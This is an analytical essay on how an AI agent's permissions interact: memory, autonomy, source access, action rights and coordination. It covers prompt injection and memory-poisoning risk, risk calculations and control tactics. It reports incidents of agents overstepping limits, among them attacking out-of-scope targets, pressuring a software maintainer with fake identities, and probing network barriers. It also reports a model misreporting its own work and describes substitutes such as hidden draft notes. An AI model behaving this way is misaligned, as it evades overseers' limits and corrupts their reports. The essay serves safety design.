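Coordination can combine permissions within a single session. Suppose a reading agent handles strangers' messages and private mail but can't send anything outside the system. It passes tasks to a sending agent, which can use private files and send mail but never reads strangers' messages directly. Each agent has a permitted pair of properties, but if the reading agent passes on an injected instruction, the two together have all three: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to send messages outside the system.

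Safin and Balta count delegation as an increase in autonomy, since a subagent takes over work that a person would otherwise do. Their approach accounts for the lost human check but not for the agents' combined permissions. Spera's test accounts for those permissions because it checks everything a group of agents can do together. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group.

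Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof assumes that the agent can run arbitrary programs. If a deployer removes the send function from a mail assistant that has a few simple tools, the assistant can't send mail whatever its model produces, so the deployer doesn't need such a prediction.

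The risk from a group of agents depends on how much they can pass to one another. Adding up their permissions assumes the worst case, in which every agent can use whatever the others have. *L3M* (2026) describes a private agent that can read a project's files but has no network access, and a research agent that can search for papers but can't read the files. They communicate only by messages. If the private agent can send at most *k* bytes in total, and the agents have no other way to signal, the research agent can't leak more than *k* bytes of information about the project, however many searches it runs.

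This limits how much information can leak, but not how valuable it is. A six-digit password-reset code, for example, fits in three bytes. The total also grows if the agents keep exchanging messages, and each reply from the research agent could contain an injected request for new information from the private agent. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total. *AgentLeak* (2026) points out that current frameworks can check what enters and leaves a system of agents but can't monitor or restrict the messages between those agents.

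Shared files and memory can also reinforce each other without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public experiment in which four agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

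Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared files spread the mistake and that stored memories helped make it hard to correct. An agent with no memory or stored files would have started its next session without the false belief. This is one case with no comparison group, but it shows why deployers should assess memory and coordination together when agents can write to the same files.

### A worked example with invented numbers

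A simple calculation shows how much one setting can change the effect of another. Every number in the example is invented. Suppose the mail assistant reads 200 outside messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. The assistant obeys 5% of the hostile messages by sending something harmful:

200 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.01 harmful actions a day

The assistant would send one harmful message every 100 days on average. If a person approves every outgoing message and stops 80% of the harmful ones, the rate falls to one every 500 days.

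Now suppose the deployer removes the approval gate and adds memory. In addition to the messages that the assistant obeys immediately, 5% of hostile messages leave a false entry. The assistant uses each entry in six later sessions and acts on it in 60% of them:

200 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 6 × 0.6 = 0.036 additional harmful actions a day

The total is 0.046 a day, or about one every 22 days. The table shows all the combinations, assuming that a reviewer also stops 80% of the harmful actions caused by memory.

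| Harmful messages sent per day | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| A person approves every message | 0.002 | 0.0092 |
| No right to send | 0 | 0 |

Memory adds 0.036 harmful actions a day when the assistant can act without approval, 0.0072 when it needs approval, and none when it can't send messages, so the risk from memory depends on the other settings. An assistant with both memory and an approval requirement is almost as risky as one with neither, so a deployer who adds both might wrongly assume that requiring approval has made the assistant much safer.

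The zeros apply only to sending. Hostile messages would still leave a false entry in memory about every 100 days, and these entries could distort the assistant's summaries. If the deployer restored the right to send after a year, that would also reopen a closed path, because memory might already hold three or four false entries.

Some of the invented rates can be compared with measurements. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that attacks through persistent memory succeeded 45.1% to 49.3% of the time, depending on the software framework. Pulipaka and colleagues measured rates of 60% to 89% for false memories about tool use. If the invented 60% were replaced with 45% or 89%, memory would contribute 0.027 or 0.053 harmful actions a day. The 80% catch rate looks much more optimistic. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's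 paid testers did, would reduce the original 0.01 only to about 0.0086.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

Multiplying the rates is correct only if each rate stays the same regardless of what happened at the earlier steps. The reviewer's 80% may not stay the same, because the reviewer sees only the hostile messages that fooled the assistant, and these may be the most convincing ones. If the reviewer stops only half of them, the rate with approval and no memory is 0.005 instead of 0.002.

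Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Memory can also make the reviewer's job harder. When a harmful reply responds directly to a stranger's message, the reviewer can see who asked for it, but an action based on a stored preference may look like something the user wanted. If the reviewer stops 80% of the direct actions but only 40% of those caused by memory, the total with approval rises from 0.0092 to 0.0236.

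The six later uses may not be independent either. Lin and colleagues describe research in which later updates to memory renewed a hostile entry. Suppose each use has a 10% chance of creating a new copy, which then lasts for six sessions of its own. Each entry would produce 0.6 copies on average, those copies would produce more, and the total would be:

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 entries

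Memory's contribution would then rise from 0.036 to 0.09 harmful actions a day once the copies had built up. If each use had a one-in-six chance of creating a copy, every entry would replace itself on average, and the total would have no upper limit until someone deleted the entries.

Adding coordination can also make user approval less effective, because reviewers tire as they have more to approve. Suppose the deployer adds subagents that send their own messages, so the user has to approve 200 a day instead of 40, and the share of harmful actions the user stops falls from 80% to 30%. Even if the number of hostile messages stays the same and the assistant has no memory, the rate of harmful actions that get through rises from 0.002 to 0.007.

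Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the deployer can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

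## Whether one kind of agency can be granted without the others

Since the settings affect one another's risk, a deployer might want to grant only one, such as letting an assistant work all night but not send anything. This is worth doing only if the assistant is still useful under the restriction and the restriction holds.

### The separability claim

The separability claim is that, for a fixed model, a deployer can raise any one setting while keeping any other low and still get a useful assistant, meaning one that does some real job better than the same model with both settings low. The five settings form 20 ordered pairs, because high memory with low source access is a different case from high source access with low memory. One good example is enough to establish the claim for a pair, so the claim doesn't require every configuration to suit every job.

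The claim can be true even if the settings affect one another's risk, because it is only about what a deployer can adjust and whether the result is useful.

People can mean three different things when they call two settings separable.

| Sense | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptually distinct | The level of one setting doesn't imply the level of the other | By definition, every system that is high on one is high on the other |
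| Technically adjustable | A deployer can change one setting while the other stays where it was | Turning a setting off leaves its effect in place, or changes the other setting too |
| Stable under pressure | The configuration lasts when users, competitors or the model itself push against it | Deployers who raise one setting usually end up raising the other, or agents regularly work around the low one |

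These senses explain an apparent disagreement about autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as independent of an agent's tools, while Safin and Balta reply that organisations in regulated fields can't choose the two independently. Safin and Balta still draw the two as perpendicular axes, so they accept that they are conceptually distinct. They object that an organisation can't sustain every combination of the two, which is a point about stability.

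### Assistants with one setting raised

Each row of the table raises a different setting. The first two examples are the read-only monitor and the human-triggered tool.

| Raised | Held low | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Action rights | An agent scans new laws all day and posts briefings | It can't act on what it finds |
| Action rights | Autonomy | An official triggers each update to a public record | No work happens while the official is away |
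| Source access | Memory | An assistant searches ten years of mail for a contract, starting afresh each time | The user has to repeat which version they prefer |
| Memory | Source access | A language tutor remembers a pupil's mistakes but reads only what the pupil types | It can't bring in new articles from the web |
| Coordination | Action rights | Several subagents compare conference venues and write a report | Someone else has to book the hall |

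Some of the other 15 pairs are harder to fill. High coordination with low autonomy would mean a person approves every message between agents. This could suit a negotiation with a hotel, which might take six messages, but would be impractical for a team of agents that exchanges thousands.

An older argument that kinds of agency can be separated concerns the difference between a tool and an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky's version, which divides a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure, such as travel time. A tool then shows the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, and so could choose to build either a tool or an agent. His example, like Mutlu's, was Google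 Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

Likewise, the harness around a language model can either run a tool call or show it to the user. This is good evidence that action rights are technically adjustable, but not that people will keep choosing the version that only displays its answer.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends the argument to systems that exceed human ability. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems that can together perform any task, although no single system has to perform them all. He was responding to the assumption that a superintelligent system would be a single agent with broad goals of its own. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

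Drexler's main example is translation. A translator that knew psychology, history and chemistry would produce better translations, but its job would still be to turn one text into another, and each job would end when the translation was finished. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something else counts against it. A system can therefore have very broad knowledge but only a narrow task and no right to act on the world.

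The collection is broad because some services develop new services and others coordinate existing ones. Drexler argues that this removes much of the reason to build a general agent, because customers pay for particular results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and no single result requires every skill.

His model also separates learning from use. A developer can collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train an improved system centrally and send a fixed version back to each car. The cars benefit from past experience without keeping memories of their own. An assistant's developer could do something similar, but would then hold the users' data.

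Drexler lists several limits that developers can impose without understanding how a model represents information. They can restrict what the model receives, restart it from an earlier saved state to control what it retains, and train specialist models for parts of a larger job. The first two closely resemble limits on source access and memory.

Drexler expected different services to rely on differently trained components, but one large language model can now translate, program and plan. A company that sells this language model as a translator restricts its task without removing its other skills, so the restriction depends more on the harness. The services model is therefore a better argument that the kinds of agency are conceptually distinct than that they will stay separate.

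The model also relies heavily on coordination to keep each component's agency low. Together, restricted agents can have a combination of permissions that none of them has alone, as with the reading and sending agents. Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it.

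Drexler restated the argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, reported the essay as new in January 2026 and credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. That supports his description of the industry, but it is weaker evidence for his safety argument, because a service can also be an agent that works all night with access to someone's mail.

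### Pressure from users and competitors

Gwern argues that users will abandon Karnofsky's tools for agents, partly because people slow the work down. If a trading decision takes the software five seconds and a person another five to confirm, the firm can at most double its speed by making the software faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the steps left unimproved limit the gain from improving the others.

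The calculation also shows that a better model gives the firm more reason to raise autonomy, even if nobody has changed a setting. At first, removing the person would double the firm's speed. Once the software is ten times faster, a decision takes 5.5 seconds with the person and 0.5 seconds without, so removing the person would make the firm 11 times faster.

Human input may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose between the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. Customers also tend to want the result itself rather than help getting it, just as a traveller would rather be driven than given directions.

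Gwern also argues that systems that choose actions learn and reason better. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then played against itself. Self-play let it explore positions missing from those games and raised it from professional to superhuman strength. Other systems improve by choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, or when to use an external memory or database. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

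The learning argument has a limited effect on the settings. Choosing what to examine happens inside the computation, and choosing training examples happens during training, so a developer can use both methods to build a model that a deployer then connects to no outside tools. Using a database requires source access, and an external memory may require storage between sessions, but neither requires permission to send mail. The short proof compares performance without counting the damage from harmful actions, so a deployer might reasonably accept slightly worse performance to rule out an irreversible mistake.

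The argument about speed is harder to answer, but it mainly concerns autonomy. Drexler replies that only some decisions are urgent. Missile defence and high-frequency trading favour automatic control, while strategic planning usually leaves time for a person to choose between options. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options. A person can even approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses, as nuclear planners have done.

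Designers can therefore reduce the time oversight takes by asking users about plans instead of individual steps. If an agent works for ten hours and its user spends five minutes approving the plan, the approval takes less than 1% of the total time. But if the agent becomes ten times faster, the same five minutes are almost 8% of the total, so Drexler's reply only weakens the pressure.

Some pressures also keep settings low. Safin and Balta point out that data protection law, in addition to the AI Act's oversight requirement, restricts what an agent may read. They also cite research in which people considered decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than those involving a human. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

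Existing measurements don't settle whether one kind of agency can be granted without the others. Stein found that action tools made up a growing share of downloads, and Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically, but neither tracked whether memory, access and autonomy rose together in the same deployments. A researcher could record all five settings in a sample of assistants over several model generations. If most of the read-only monitors gained write access and long-term memory, that would suggest that the settings are hard to keep separate over time. Gwern's prediction would look too strong if many of the monitors stayed read-only even where their competitors sold more autonomous products.

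The tool's own advice could add to the pressure. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A mail assistant that can only give advice might correctly tell its user that the quickest way to clear the inbox is to let it send replies. The user can refuse, or ask for a plan that doesn't involve the assistant, but people who have found its advice reliable for months may be inclined to agree.

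### Long tasks

A configuration that works for a short job may be useless for a long one. Suppose the mail assistant organises a conference over three months. It has to read the speakers' replies, remember what each has agreed to, send reminders and change the schedule when someone cancels. Without access to the mailbox, it needs the user to paste in every reply. Without memory, it has to reconstruct the arrangements in each session, and it will miss anything the user mentioned only in an earlier conversation. Without permission to send mail, it leaves hundreds of drafts for the user to send.

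This objection is mainly about whether the restricted assistant is useful. The deployer can still switch memory off, but may then have an assistant nobody wants for this job.

A long job requires a minimum level for several settings at once, but the deployer can still choose how far above that minimum to set each one. The conference assistant can keep notes that expire when the event ends, read one conference mailbox instead of the user's private mail, and send routine reminders while leaving contracts as drafts.

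Drexler would also divide the job. He points out that biomedical research already consists of many tasks, including experiments, data analysis, project management and regulation, and that it would not be sensible to teach a system all of it as one task. His newer essay describes the same division of work in large organisations, where planners propose alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational teams work within set budgets, and monitors report problems. In the conference example, one agent could maintain a table of the speakers' replies and another could draft reminders from it, without either having access to everything.

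Dividing a job among agents works best when the parts are fairly independent. When each step depends on earlier ones, as in Kim and colleagues' planning task, dividing the job may reduce each agent's access but make the job harder. The agents also have to coordinate more, so the deployer has replaced one kind of agency with another.

An experiment could show how much of the objection is true. Researchers could give each of five settings two levels and run one model in all 32 configurations, on tasks that take a person an hour, a day and a month. The claim that one kind of agency can be granted without the others would fail for long tasks if configurations with one setting low did no better than the configuration with every setting low. It would hold if some settings, such as permanent memory or payment rights, made little difference to the longest tasks.

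### Substitutes for a missing setting

A capable agent may also regain an ability that the deployer has turned off. Suppose the mail assistant has no memory tool but can save drafts. It writes "The user prefers afternoon meetings" in a draft with no recipient, finds the draft a week later and follows it. Memory is off in the product's settings, but the assistant has still used information from one session in another.

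Two agents that can't message each other directly could likewise communicate through a shared calendar, with one creating an entry that contains a request and the other reading it. OpenAI learned, in an incident that harmed Hugging Face, that agents it meant to isolate could find somewhere to leave messages for one another.

| Setting held low | Possible substitute | What makes it possible | How a deployer can close it |
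|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes in a draft, file or calendar entry | The assistant can write somewhere that a later session can read | Delete or hide its earlier writings when a session ends |
| Coordination | Requests left on a shared page | One agent can write somewhere that another can read | Give each agent separate storage |
| Action rights | Data placed in a web address | The assistant can request any address | Allow only approved addresses |
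| Source access | Asking another agent to read a file and report its contents | The other agent has wider access | Apply the original user's permissions to the request |
| Autonomy | One script that performs 40 actions after a single approval | The gate covers the script as a whole | Check each action when the script runs |

The substitutes for memory and coordination follow a simple rule. Let *W* be the places where an agent can write and *R* the places that a later session can read. If some place belongs to both, and its contents survive between sessions, the agent has a form of memory:

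W ∩ R ≠ ∅

If *R* instead belongs to a different agent, the two agents can coordinate. A deployer who grants wide source access and wide action rights over the same files therefore also makes memory and coordination possible, even if the settings page shows both as turned off.

This limits the separability claim, which still holds for pairs of settings. For example, an assistant that can send dictated messages but can't read any stored text has high action rights and no memory. But some combinations of three settings aren't possible. An assistant can't have full rights to read and write the same lasting set of files and also have no way to keep a memory.

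A deployer can often grant one kind of agency without another by arranging storage carefully. Restarting a system from an earlier state, as Drexler suggests, would remove hidden notes only if it also restored the files the system can change. But a mail assistant that can't see its earlier drafts might write the same reply twice, and one that can't see its own sent mail can't follow a conversation properly.

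Substitution also requires a model that finds and uses the alternative. Researchers could remove an assistant's memory tool, leave it a writable folder, and give it tasks that would be easier with notes from earlier sessions. If the assistant rarely used the folder for notes, the memory setting would work well enough in practice. If stronger models used it more often, a configuration that was secure with one model could fail after an upgrade to a stronger one.

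### Goal-directedness comes from training

A deployer can take away an assistant's tools without changing how persistently the model pursues a goal. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) argues that existing accounts of goal-directed behaviour, such as expected utility maximisation, miss important details. He instead describes it in terms of six abilities, each of which a system can have to varying degrees. The table lists these abilities and shows whether and how a mail assistant's settings could affect each one.

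| Ability | Meaning | What the settings can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it | Very little |
| Planning | It considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | The length of a run, but not the skill |
| Consequentialism | It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Which plans it can carry out, but not how it compares them |
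| Scale | Its choices take account of distant and long-term effects | How long it can follow a plan |
| Coherence | Its parts work together towards the plan it judges best | How easily separate sessions or agents can cooperate |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plan when circumstances change | Which alternatives are available |

None of the settings removes any of these abilities. An approval gate stops the assistant from sending a message but not from looking for another way to reach the recipient. Ngo also distinguishes between the objective developers design a system for and the goals it comes to have. A company might train a model to complete office tasks and get one that keeps trying to complete them after being told to stop.

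If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* makes the stronger claim that developers can't prevent this just by wanting a tool. The page, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and agent-like. It mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. If this tendency is general, keeping any kind of agency at a low setting will become harder as models become more capable.

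Drexler disagrees about how general it is. He argues that evolution favoured animals that preserved themselves, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. A model can reason about survival or behave in a goal-directed way without having a lasting goal of its own. He accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would probably seek resources and resist shutdown. But he thinks this depends on how people design systems and tasks, and that a bounded job with a deadline and a budget gives a system no reason to do either.

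The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on bounded tasks alone. Each agent had a limited assignment, yet many attacked another company when they couldn't complete it. A deadline doesn't make every method used before it acceptable. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants because the test's conditions were unusual.

Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose changing the training instead. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have high intelligence but as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would report their uncertainty. The system could also safeguard an ordinary agent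 by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the probability was too high.

The proposal supports the idea that kinds of agency can be separated, because it treats goal-directedness as something a developer might reduce during training. A deployer with a fixed model can't do this. The proposal also accepts the objection that removing tools from a strongly goal-directed model isn't enough.

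Even a successful Scientist AI might not remain a tool. A user could ask it which email is most likely to get a meeting, have a script send that email, and then ask what to do next. The model would only answer questions, but the script and the model together would pursue a goal. Gwern's economic argument suggests that someone would build this script if it saved enough time. So a developer who wants to keep such a model non-agentic also has to control how other people connect it to tools.

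Goal-directedness mainly affects whether a configuration is stable. The settings remain conceptually distinct, and a deployer can still change them one at a time. To measure this effect on stability, researchers could keep an assistant's settings and tasks fixed, replace only the model, and count how often each model tried to get around a limit. They would need models of similar capability that differ in persistence, because a model that never finds a way around the limit might be obedient or might lack the skill.

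## Who sets the limits and what enforces them

A persistent model is less of a problem when its limits don't depend on it following instructions. A mail assistant with no sending function can't send mail, however persistently it pursues a task. If it can send mail and the user has only told it not to, the limit holds only if the model follows that instruction.

### Who holds each setting

Several parties can restrict the same assistant. The table shows what each one typically controls.

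| Setting | Model developer | Deploying organisation | User | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Trains the model to ask or to carry on | Decides which actions need approval | Picks a mode, approves, interrupts | Answers a subagent's questions in place of a person |
| Source access | Has little control after release | Issues accounts and connects data | Connects a mailbox or folder | Passes on extracts from files it can read |
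| Action rights | Trains the model to refuse some actions | Chooses tools and credentials | Grants or refuses a tool | Asks an agent with more tools to act |
| Memory | Builds the memory tool, if it also sells the assistant | Sets how long entries last | Reads, edits and deletes entries | Writes to a shared store |
| Coordination | Trains the model to delegate | Decides which agents can connect | Asks for one agent or a team | Recruits subagents, if it has a tool for that |

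The owner of the receiving system, such as a bank or a mail server, also has a say. When all the parties enforce their limits with software, disagreements are easy to settle. If *D*, *O*, *U* and *R* are the actions that the developer, the organisation, the user and the receiving system each allow, the assistant can carry out only those in all four sets:

D ∩ O ∩ U ∩ R

When several parties set limits on an assistant, the strictest limit applies, even if the other parties don't know about it. For example, if a user lets the assistant email a contract to a client but the company's mail server blocks attachments to outside addresses, the assistant can't send the contract.

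If a company's standing instructions forbid discussing prices and a user asks for a price, both the instructions and the request are text in the same context window, and the model has to choose between them. A developer can train the model to give the company's text more weight, but no separate check guarantees that it will.

### When the model has to respect the limit

An instructed limit is text that works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit works outside the model, through credentials, a sandbox or the receiving system. Instructions can fail because nobody wrote them down, because software drops them from the context, as probably happened to Summer Yue's, or because an injected instruction overrides them.

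Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 largely illustrate an unwritten limit. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

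Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model oversteps, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files in public for others to use, and later agents found them.

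According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. But the prompt didn't say what they were allowed to do on the internet, which AISI had left open so that they could download tools. A human tester would probably have understood that deceiving strangers was forbidden, but the agents didn't reliably infer this.

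The fact that the limit was unwritten doesn't fully explain why agents overstepped it. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still investigating whether the agents knew the people they contacted were real.

The incident also shows that limits set by different parties can leave gaps. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities, and had itself given them internet access. GitHub's terms of service prohibited some of what the agents did, but written terms can't block an action by themselves. The malicious code didn't get in because a person at the receiving end had the power to reject it. AISI now plans finer network controls and live monitoring, and concludes that containment shouldn't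 depend on whether a model tests its boundaries.

### Tests with an explicit limit

AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, which were simulations run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, are better evidence about disobedience. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some of them, AISI explicitly told the model that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and the model attacked other simulated targets anyway. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not expressly forbidden.

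GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Both results could be correct. AISI counted completed attacks, so its figure rises with a model's hacking skill as well as its willingness to overstep. GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. A model could learn to respect limits in that situation and still break them in others. A deployer therefore can't use either percentage to estimate how often a model would disobey an instruction to leave the client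 folder alone.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Such inaccuracy is a serious problem for a user who supervises the agent by reading its summary in the morning. A log of tool calls recorded by the harness would be more reliable, because the model doesn't write it.

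Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A user who gives an assistant a long job wants it to try other methods when a tool fails, but may not have authorised all of them.

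OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. This is useful, but a model that formats a spreadsheet exactly as asked can still open files it shouldn't.

### How enforced limits fail

Enforced limits can also fail, usually because someone misconfigured them or overlooked a gap. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told models during a security exercise that they had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI says that one of its models broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The instruction didn't work as a backup because it only told the models, incorrectly,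 that they had no access.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with its own barriers. After the Hugging Face incident, it reduced the connections available to models in training but kept some, such as those for logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had agents search for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave limited internet access. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it in October with no internet access.

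These failures are still easier to deal with than a model's failure to follow instructions. Engineers can list the connections, test each one and close those that leak. If a model doesn't follow an instruction once in 200 runs, they can rewrite the instruction or retrain the model, but they can't identify the part they fixed.

Enforced limits are also too crude for some judgements. A mail server can block messages to unknown recipients, but it can't detect a tactless reply or the mention of a biopsy that the user would rather keep private. A deployer has to leave these judgements to instructions or a human reader, and should use enforced limits for actions where a mistake would be serious.

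### Six tactics for moving a setting

Safin and Balta describe six tactics designers can use to change what an agent does alone and what it can access. The table shows which setting each tactic changes and what makes it effective.

| Tactic | What the designer does | Setting it moves | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Halts the work at a fixed step until a person responds | Autonomy, down | The workflow software |
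| Escalation | Has the agent hand doubtful cases to a person | Autonomy, down for those cases | The agent's judgement, or a threshold in software |
| Delegation | Gives part of the job to another agent instead of a person | Autonomy and coordination, up | The second agent's reliability and its own limits |
| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes a tool | Source access or action rights, up or down | The harness |
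| Tool fencing | Restricts what a tool will accept | Source access or action rights, down | The tool's own checks |
| Write staging | Holds a change as a draft until a separate step commits it | Action rights, down | The draft system |

None of the tactics is specific to memory. A designer can remove a memory tool or restrict it to certain kinds of entry, but the expiry dates and source records discussed earlier need separate work.

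Fencing can restrict what a request targets or the values it contains. For example, a search tool might cover only one document collection, and a tool that updates records might reject changes to fields reserved for human staff.

Safin and Balta's document-routing system shows how the tactics work together. The designers blocked every write operation the job didn't need, then gave the system two tools, one to extract text from documents and one to send email. The email tool allowed a system that could only read to act, so the designers had to reconsider its autonomy. They eventually replaced their checkpoint with escalation based on a confidence threshold in software, which the model can't simply skip.

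The system also delegates work to two subagents, one that summarises each document and one that justifies the proposed classification. Safin and Balta value the justification as part of the audit trail. However, the second subagent writes it from the summary and the classifier's output, so an auditor may read a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the classifier reached its decision.

The other example matches applicants with public funding programmes. One stage turns each programme's written criteria into executable eligibility rules, and no human approves the individual rules. These rules run in a sandbox, so they can't reach outside systems. In the next stage, applicants check a profile the system made from their project description. If the system can't determine whether a project is eligible, it tells the applicant and leaves the judgement to them.

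These limits don't prevent errors in the rules themselves. If the agent misreads a criterion and writes a rule that excludes all charities, the sandbox will run that rule safely and the system will reject every charity without signalling any uncertainty. An applicant can correct their own profile but can't see the faulty rule. Reviewing each rule once, before anyone uses it, would probably prevent more harm than asking every applicant to check their profile.

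### Permission by kind of action, with an end date

A single level of autonomy for a whole agent is often too coarse. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises for SANS, a security-training organisation, sets a separate level for each kind of action. It has five levels:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves each action.
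- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits its work afterwards.

The table applies the matrix to the overnight mail assistant, with levels chosen for illustration.

| Kind of action | What a mistake could cost | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Changes nothing, but may expose private data | Independent |
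| Write | Someone can usually restore the earlier state, with some effort | Conditional |
| Send | Nobody can unsend a message | Supervised |
| Spend | The money may be gone before anyone looks | Advisory |
| Delete | The loss may be permanent | Supervised |

Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. A wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message, so a person should approve each deletion. But if the agent moves suspicious messages to a recoverable quarantine instead, an administrator can restore any it removed by mistake, and the agent can handle routine cases alone. This applies write staging to deletion and lets the organisation give the agent more autonomy by reducing its action rights.

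Each row of the matrix covers one workflow. It lists the person who answers for the agent's actions, the point at which someone can approve or reverse them, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision. Every grant of autonomy has an end date. An agent might start at the supervised level, move up if its record is good, and move down if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model also reopens the decision, because the agent's autonomy was based on its record with the old model.

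A good record is weaker evidence than it may appear. If an agent removes 300 messages without a known mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, using a 95% confidence limit. At 5,000 removals a quarter, that would be 50 lost messages. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle deliberate attacks if nobody attacked it during the trial, and it counts only the mistakes that someone noticed.

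The matrix can understate the risk of saving notes to memory. A false note can influence many later sessions before anyone finds it, but a deployer might let the assistant save notes freely because each would count as a write that is easy to delete. Setting a level for each action separately can also hide dangerous combinations, such as when an agent that can send mail also reads private files and strangers' messages on its own.

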